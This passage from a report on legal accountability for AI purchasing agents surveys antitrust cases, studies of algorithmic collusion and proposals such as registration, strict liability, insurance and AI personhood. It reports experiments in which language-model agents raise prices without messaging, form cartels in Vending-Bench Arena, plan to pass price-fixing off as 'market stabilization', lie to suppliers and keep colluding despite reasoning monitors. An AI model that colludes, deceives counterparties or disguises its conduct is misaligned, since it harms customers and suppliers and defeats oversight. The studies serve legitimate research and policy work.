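US enforcers have also targeted companies that supply the same software to competing firms. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. A California law in force since January 2026 specifically covers shared pricing algorithms, but a violation still requires either a conspiracy or coercion. The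 law would therefore probably not apply to the cafés whose agents only watched each other's bids.

Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company must understand how its pricing technology works. A company that pays a fine may still try to recover it from its AI supplier, and PYMNTS expects the two to disagree over who should have prevented the agreement.

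### Do AI agents collude without exchanging messages?

Research on this question predates language models. In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs charged more than the competitive price and punished any rival that cut its price. Many economists doubted that real firms would use such programs, because they took so long to train and competitors could exploit them.

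Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. After each round, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was software. The number of units that seller 1 sold depended on both prices:

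q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Each unit cost the seller $1 in the simplest version. From this formula, one can calculate what a seller gains by undercutting:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit per round | Seller 2's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, about $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, about $1.92 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
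| Seller 1 undercuts at $1.66, seller 2 stays at $1.92 | $41.20 | $20.10 |

A seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns an extra $7.50 for one round. If the rival responds by permanently cutting its price to the competitive level, each seller earns $11.40 less in every later round. High prices can therefore last without an agreement if both sellers care about future profits and expect retaliation.

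The wording of the prompt strongly affected the prices. Fish and colleagues tested two versions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and told the agents to explore different pricing strategies. The first then repeated the importance of profit, while the second mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither version told the agents to collude or mentioned competition law.

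To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had originally. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. These auctions are closer to the café example because the agents are buyers and collusion keeps bids low.

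Pairing different models may not prevent collusion. In one run in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model kept its price just below a smaller model's $1.80, and its output listed avoiding a price war as one reason.

Explicit instructions not to collude worked much better in the same study, but they overshot, and prices fell to about 29% below the competitive level. In Fish and colleagues' market, a cut of that size would lower the price to about $1.05, five cents above the seller's cost. A firm might therefore be reluctant to give its agents that instruction, at least without testing how they respond.

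In these experiments, customers paid more even though there were no messages that a court could treat as an agreement. This is the most worrying result, and the law is weakest in such cases.

### What AI agents do when they can send messages

AI agents usually collude more easily when they can exchange messages. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulated market in which sellers colluded far more often once they could message each other. The sellers colluded less when a regulator was watching and more when an authority figure pressured them. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, reports that all the models tested used a messaging channel to agree on minimum prices over eight rounds, although no prompt suggested it.

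Andon Labs, a company that worked on Project Vend, has tested newer models in simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, competing agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other.

| Test in 2026 | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June, five Arena games | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
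| June, other business simulations | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12 |
| Summer, six Arena games | Claude Opus 5 and competitors | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| September, four Arena games | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | No model colluded |

The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap as large as 9 against 4 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5's reasoning in one Arena run described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later included the option of a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization." A prosecutor would value a similar email from a human manager as evidence of the firm's intent, but it is less clear whether a model's text can serve that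 purpose.

The agreements were often unstable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price in a summer test. The agents, which were paying $1.50 for drinks, agreed to charge at least $2.15, but Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to Sizov's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026). When Opus 5 matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened. Breaking the deal would not necessarily help the firms in court, because an agreement to fix prices can be illegal even if nobody keeps to it.

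The September results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggest that more capable models do not inevitably collude. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and rejected it each time, although four games are a small sample. All three models still lied to suppliers.

The prompts limit how far these results apply to real businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents in the single-player version are told that they "will be judged solely on" their bank balance after a year. The Arena lets agents work together but scores each one separately. A café owner who asks only for the lowest price is giving instructions closer to those in the test, while one who also mentions suppliers' welfare or the law might see less collusion. Some of Fable 5's reasoning also referred to the simulation, so it might have acted differently with real customers.

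Reading an agent's reasoning does not reliably catch collusion either. In one study described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the model whose written reasoning best reflected its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. According to the survey, no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding, because the pattern appears only across firms.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

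Financial regulators have dealt with harmful trading software for years, often without having to decide what anyone intended. Knight Capital was a large US brokerage firm that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. Shortly before 1 August 2012, it installed new software on its order system, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, customer orders activated an obsolete program on that server. The program kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

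In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and needed a rescue by investors. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. This 2010 rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors. The limits must cover customers' orders as well as the broker's own, and the broker generally must control them itself. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC needed to show only that Knight's controls were inadequate, without proving that anyone at Knight meant to disrupt the market or asking what the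 program "intended".

### Testing, kill switches and named managers

EU rules that have applied since 2018 go further. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator, test programs before using them and set limits on the price, value and number of orders. They also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. For each order, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. These duties apply to the coffee importer only if it counts as an investment firm or falls under related rules. Otherwise, the broker that gives it market access bears much of the burden.

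The UK also makes individual managers answerable. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager personally if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier during a failed computer migration. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who lets an outside company's AI agent trade without checking the controls. Gong and colleagues include a similar duty in their design, which gives every financial AI agent a named human owner.

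Securities regulators mostly apply these existing rules to AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology, leaving its general rules in place. The British FCA's planned framework for agents may add more specific duties.

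### Would trading rules work for ordinary purchases?

Regulators know whom to supervise in financial markets. The United States has a little over 3,000 brokerage firms, and orders can reach a stock exchange only through one of its members. The country also has more than 30 million small businesses, any of which could use an AI agent to buy supplies, and a regulator could not inspect them all. Some of the firms that sell to or compete with them are abroad. Competition law can often reach foreign firms whose conduct affects the local market, but collecting evidence or a fine from a tiny one may cost more than it is worth.

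Compliance would also be disproportionately expensive for many users. A bank can afford a separate system for testing its trading programs, but a café that saves $2,000 a year by using an AI agent cannot spend $10,000 on testing it. Naming a responsible manager would also add little at the café, which has only one owner. The UK regime helps mainly in large firms, where several managers can each say the problem was somebody else's job.

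Trading controls are also better at stopping runaway orders than at stopping collusion. A limit on order size could have stopped Knight's losses much earlier, and a similar limit could stop the café's agent from ordering 500 boxes of cups. But a size limit wouldn't prevent an $8 cap on coffee beans, because every bid would be small and within the agent's authority. To notice the cap, someone would have to compare bids from all three cafés. US regulators can make similar comparisons for shares because brokers and exchanges send order records to a central database. Nobody collects equivalent records for coffee beans, so an investigation would probably have to start with a complaint from the roaster.

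## What would make someone answerable for an AI agent's transactions?

Someone who loses money through an unfamiliar AI agent may not know who runs it, and the operator may be unable to pay. Reformers have proposed six main remedies: fuller mandates, registration, stricter liability, compulsory insurance or bonds, a duty of loyalty, and legal personhood for AI agents. Wagman combines three of them: mandates that record what the user wants, rules that settle in advance who pays for mistakes, and a duty for providers to act in their users' interests.

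### Mandates that record the purpose

Wagman proposes that a mandate include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and when the agent must ask them. The café owner's mandate for oat milk could state that a customer has a nut allergy, that a late delivery is better than a substitute, and that the agent must ask before changing the product. The seller's software, the payment company and anyone judging a later dispute could each check the parts that concern them. If the agents had to pass the mandate on intact, the nut warning would reach the agent handling the milk order.

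Software can check an instruction like "no nuts" against a list of ingredients, but it can't reliably judge whether a concert seat is close enough to the stage. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable also doubted that consumers would understand the mandates they give agents. They thought this might lead to standard, pre-set instructions that make agents much less useful.

Stating the purpose of a purchase in the mandate could help settle a dispute, even if software cannot check that purpose. But a full mandate may reveal that the owner is ill or on a tight budget. The mandate could instead carry a hash of the owner's instructions, and the owner would produce the text only in a dispute. The owner would still have to disclose any warning the seller needs to act on, such as an allergy.

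### A register of AI agents

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a national register that links each AI agent's signing key to a company with identifiable human owners. A merchant's software would check the key in a fraction of a second. The merchant would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could obtain it, much as they can ask a bank who holds a card.

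Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because some sellers prefer anonymous customers and others would rather avoid the expense of checking and the risk of losing a sale. They would require agents that take significant actions to register and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

Shruti Rajagopalan reaches a similar conclusion by testing five kinds of liability, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She finds that all five fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer (the person or firm that puts it to use). Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and driverless cars. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, tracing over the agent's lifetime, and suspension.

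A register can also fill up with names that don't identify anyone who can be held responsible. Shipowners have long hidden behind shell companies in countries that require little disclosure, and the operator of a dishonest AI agent could do the same. Checks on the human owners would help. So would Rajagopalan's requirement to prove ability to pay, because a shell company with no money would fail it.

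Ramil and colleagues object to a central registrar for a different reason, which is that people can copy and retire AI agents within seconds, across platforms that don't trust one another. They propose that agents instead use identifiers derived from their own keys. Such an identifier can show that the same key signed two orders, but it doesn't reveal whom to sue, so someone would still have to check the identity of the person who delegated authority to the agent.

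Honest providers would have more reason to register if registration got their agents into shops. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that a platform should not be able to refuse a certified agent merely because it is software. To qualify, the agent would need the user's permission, records that others can audit, and a way for the user to withdraw access. In their economic model, letting platforms refuse any agent discourages investment in useful ones, while an unlimited right of entry gives providers too little reason to invest in safety.

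### Liability without a guilty mind

A victim who has found the right company still needs a legal claim against it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the people and companies behind AI agents should be held to objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. Under their approach, a firm could not lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software. Users would answer for what their agents do on their behalf. Companies would answer for careless design, training or supervision, and for hosting a program that they should know may cause harm.

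Ayres and Balkin argue that when a law requires intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. That could help the roaster, because showing that no human planned the $8 cap would no longer be much of a defence.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns against copying the law on human agents too closely. A principal's liability for a human agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had. If courts applied that rule to software, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The answer to both questions is usually the provider rather than the café owner, because the provider has the test results, can change the software and probably has more money.

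Kolt also doubts that liability should depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, because AI agents are so unpredictable. Strict liability avoids that question by making the provider pay without proof of carelessness. The providers' objection about vague requests and dishonest claims would be much weaker if strict liability covered only errors that a record can prove, such as an order for 500 boxes under a mandate for 50. The law would also have to cover financial loss explicitly, because courts in many countries restrict negligence claims when nobody has been injured and no property has been damaged.

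Wagman wants these rules settled before disputes arise, but doubts that industry standards will settle them, because every company involved would prefer someone else to pay. One of Wagman's examples suggests that card networks could overcome this reluctance. When chip cards were introduced, the networks made whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses. The networks could impose that rule because banks and shops needed access to their systems. They could likewise refuse payment tokens to AI providers that won't pay for certain errors.

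### When the defendant is too poor to pay

Liability deters only people who have something to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when those who cause harm cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

Suppose a one-person bookkeeping firm with $10,000 in assets uses an AI agent to pay its clients' invoices. The agent has a 0.1% chance each year of sending $1 million of the clients' money to criminals.

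Expected harm: 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

Expected liability: 0.001 × $10,000 = $10

The bookkeeper could halve the risk by confirming new bank details by phone, which would cost $100 a year. The calls would prevent $500 of expected harm but save the bookkeeper only $5, so a bookkeeper who cares only about money won't make them. Strict liability would not change this, because a court still couldn't collect more than $10,000.

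A bond or an insurance policy increases the money available to cover losses from the agent's transactions. The table excludes administrative costs, and its figures are based on a premium equal to the expected loss.

| Arrangement | What the calls save the bookkeeper each year | Does the bookkeeper make them? | Most that the clients can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $5 | No | $10,000 |
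| Bond that brings the total at stake to $50,000 | $25 | No | $50,000 |
| Bond that brings the total at stake to $300,000 | $150 | Yes | $300,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can verify the calls | $500 | Yes | $1 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot verify the calls | $0 | No | $1 million |

A bond has to put at least $200,000 at stake for the calls to save as much as they cost. A bond that large would be expensive for a firm with $10,000. If borrowing the money cost five percentage points more than the bond earned, the firm would pay $15,000 a year for a $300,000 bond to guard against an expected loss of $1,000.

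Insurance would be much cheaper, with a premium of $1,000 a year, or $500 if the bookkeeper made the calls. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that insurance improves precautions only if the insurer can observe them. If the insurer can't observe them, the bookkeeper would be even less careful than before, because the insurer would pay the whole loss.

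Even then, the premium improves the bookkeeper's decision about whether to use the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the bookkeeper $400 a year. Without insurance, the bookkeeper would use it, because the expected liability is only $10. With insurance, the cheapest option costs $600 (the calls plus the lower premium), so the bookkeeper gives up the agent, which is the right result because it does more harm than good. If the agent earned $700 a year, it would be worth keeping, but the cost of a large bond would force the bookkeeper to give it up anyway. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell 2002) identifies this as the main drawback of requiring people to hold a minimum amount of money.

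The law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because few people would pay $500 to get rid of a $10 liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites evidence from environmental accidents that firms with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but he expects insurance to do much less good against small, frequent product failures than against rare disasters that harm outsiders. By that reasoning, the case for insuring a bookkeeper's payments is much stronger than the case for insuring every purchase of headphones.

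Insurers also need to know how often agents fail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's recorded behaviour and the setting it works in. Even with a good estimate of the average loss, many agents could fail together. An insurer with 10,000 policies like the bookkeeper's would expect ten claims a year, totalling $10 million. If all the agents ran on one model and shared its flaw, the average would be the same, but the insurer might pay nothing for centuries and then owe $10 billion at once, which would be more than it could pay.

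### Promises backed by a deposit

Small failures may suit a deposit better than a policy. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a provider makes a specific promise and deposits money behind it before anyone uses the agent. The provider of the café's agent might promise that it will pay only bank accounts on a list. The system works in four steps:

1. Software records what the agent does, and the provider publishes hashes of the records on a blockchain.
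2. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge, with a deposit of their own.
3. A verifier checks the records against the hashes and decides whether the agent broke the promise.
4. If it did, the user receives a fixed payment from whatever remains of the provider's deposit.

The café could collect after a doctored invoice without going to court. The shopper who received blue underwear probably couldn't, because software can't easily check whether an agent kept a promise to understand what the shopper meant by "pants". A fault that affected thousands of customers could also exhaust the deposit before most of them filed a claim.

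### A duty of loyalty

An AI agent can follow every instruction and still favour whoever pays its provider. OpenAI took no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. A provider that earns fees or advertising income from merchants has a conflict of interest that its users can't see. Wagman would apply rules similar to those for financial advisers, with disclosure of paid influence, a duty to serve the user, and independent checks.

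Kolt raises a harder case, in which one company supplies both the buyer's agent and the seller's. The company can hardly get the best price for both customers. A duty of loyalty might require it to keep the two agents' information separate, or at least to tell both customers that it supplies both agents.

Many bad purchases, such as a mistaken order for 500 boxes, have nothing to do with disloyalty, so the duty of loyalty would not prevent them. Kolt observes that AI agents often fail because they are not competent enough.

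The duty is more useful against losses that shoppers don't notice, because a regulator could test for them. It could give an agent the same thousand requests twice, once with paid placement and once without. If the agent chose sponsored products more often with paid placement, that would be good evidence of a breach, even if no shopper had complained.

### Could an AI agent own money and be sued?

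Arbel and colleagues also propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Anything signed with its key would count as its own act, so it could not avoid liability for the order for 500 boxes by arguing that an agent had exceeded its authority. The register could also publish each agent's limits, and the supplier's software would then reject a $3,000 order from an agent with a $500 limit.

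Arbel and colleagues argue that humans cannot watch everything their agents do, so the law needs a way to influence the agents directly. They say lawsuits could do this, because an A-corp that loses one has less money for computing, which its agents need to pursue any goal. Kolt is sceptical of financial penalties, because AI agents do not value money by default, and training them to do so could set them against their principals. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to work out that it needs money to finish its task. There is little evidence either way. Some agents in Andon Labs' vending tests formed cartels to increase their bank balances, but the tests did not include a court that could fine them.

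The A-corp also has the bookkeeper's problem. Its owners would have limited liability, so an A-corp with $10,000 would have as little reason to take care as the bookkeeper. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already make owners pay if they leave a company with too little money. They see little point in punishing owners who could not have prevented the harm, but an owner who can't prevent a particular error can still decide whether to run the agent, and limited liability makes a harmful agent look profitable. A-corps would therefore need compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

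Rajagopalan considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, and even rivers with legal status, have human officeholders whom a court can question or replace. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think attributing an AI agent's conduct to people and firms achieves the practical aims of personhood without making the agent a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that ordinary companies could hold AI systems if necessary, provided any limit on liability is transparent. These objections seem right when the provider and the user are both known, as they are for the café.

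Legal personhood for an AI agent is more useful when there is nobody else to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines an agent with no known owner that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It compares the agent to a ship, which maritime law treats as directly responsible for harm when the owner is far away. But while a court can hold a ship in harbour, it can't take money from a digital wallet without the key or the help of a stablecoin issuer. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, quoted in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), say that an agent's assets would have to be "capable of being seized by a court".

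### What legislators have done so far

The EU has gone furthest on liability, but mostly for harm other than losses from transactions. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

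The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a defective agent ordered almond milk and the café's customer fell ill, the customer might have a claim against the provider. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a shopper whose agent bought the wrong trousers or paid a fake shop. Only human beings can claim, which rules out a café that is a company. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the EU has withdrawn the European Commission's proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive and an earlier idea of "electronic personhood".

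A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability rules. Both measures cover AI in general rather than purchases specifically.

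States have been more active in ruling out legal personhood for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that do this, and lists human accountability among lawmakers' motives. Tennessee's law excludes AI from its definition of a legal person, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March, and bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

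These laws stop a company from blaming the software as if it were a separate person, but they do not specify who should pay instead. They also may not stop AI agents from running ordinary companies. *Idaho Legislation* denies personhood to AI but preserves the status of corporations. Legal scholars have argued that software could direct a company under existing US law, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Lynn LoPucki's warning that such companies could escape effective regulation. Tennessee denies personhood to AI, but it recognises organisations that software helps to govern, as Arbel and colleagues point out.

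### How the proposals compare

The scores below are judgements about what each proposal would do alone if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Identify | Reconstruct | Intervene | Sanction | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates that record purpose | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Registration | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Strict or vicarious liability | No | No | No | Yes | If the defendant can pay |
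| Compulsory insurance or bonds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, up to the limit |
| Duty of loyalty | No | Partly | No | Yes | If someone can prove the loss |
| Legal personhood with assets | If humans register as owners | Partly | Partly | Partly | Up to its assets |

No proposal does well on every criterion. Registration and insurance fit together best, because people can use a register to find the responsible person and insurance provides money to collect. Neither does much about a wrong purchase unless a liability rule makes someone pay for it.

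Each proposal also has costs for people who have done nothing wrong.

| Proposal | Privacy | Small firms | Concentration among providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates that record purpose | High, since they may reveal health or finances | Low with a standard form | Low, unless large providers control the format |
| Registration | Moderate, since the registrar knows the owners | Moderate: fees and identity checks | Moderate, if shops accept only well-known agents |
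| Strict or vicarious liability | Moderate, since providers will keep more records | High for small developers | High, since large providers can absorb losses |
| Compulsory insurance or bonds | High, if insurers monitor agents closely | High for bonds, moderate for insurance | High, if insurers favour agents with long records |
| Duty of loyalty | Low | Low to moderate | May fall, if platforms cannot favour their own sellers |
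| Legal personhood with assets | Moderate, as with registration | Moderate to high, depending on the capital required | Uncertain, since successful A-corps could accumulate wealth |

Market concentration may be the hardest of these drawbacks to reverse. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable worried that the market could settle on a few trusted providers and that customers would then find it expensive to switch. Strict rules could speed this up by driving out small developers, including those who give their software away.

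Legislators could reduce the costs by making the duties depend on the sums at risk. The roundtable discussed requiring insurance or deposits for higher-value transactions and relying on transparency for smaller ones. An agent that buys $20 of paper cups might then need only a registered owner, while the bookkeeper's agent would need insurance before it could access a client's account. The threshold would have to cover an agent's total spending, since an agent can split $1 million into 50,000 payments of $20.
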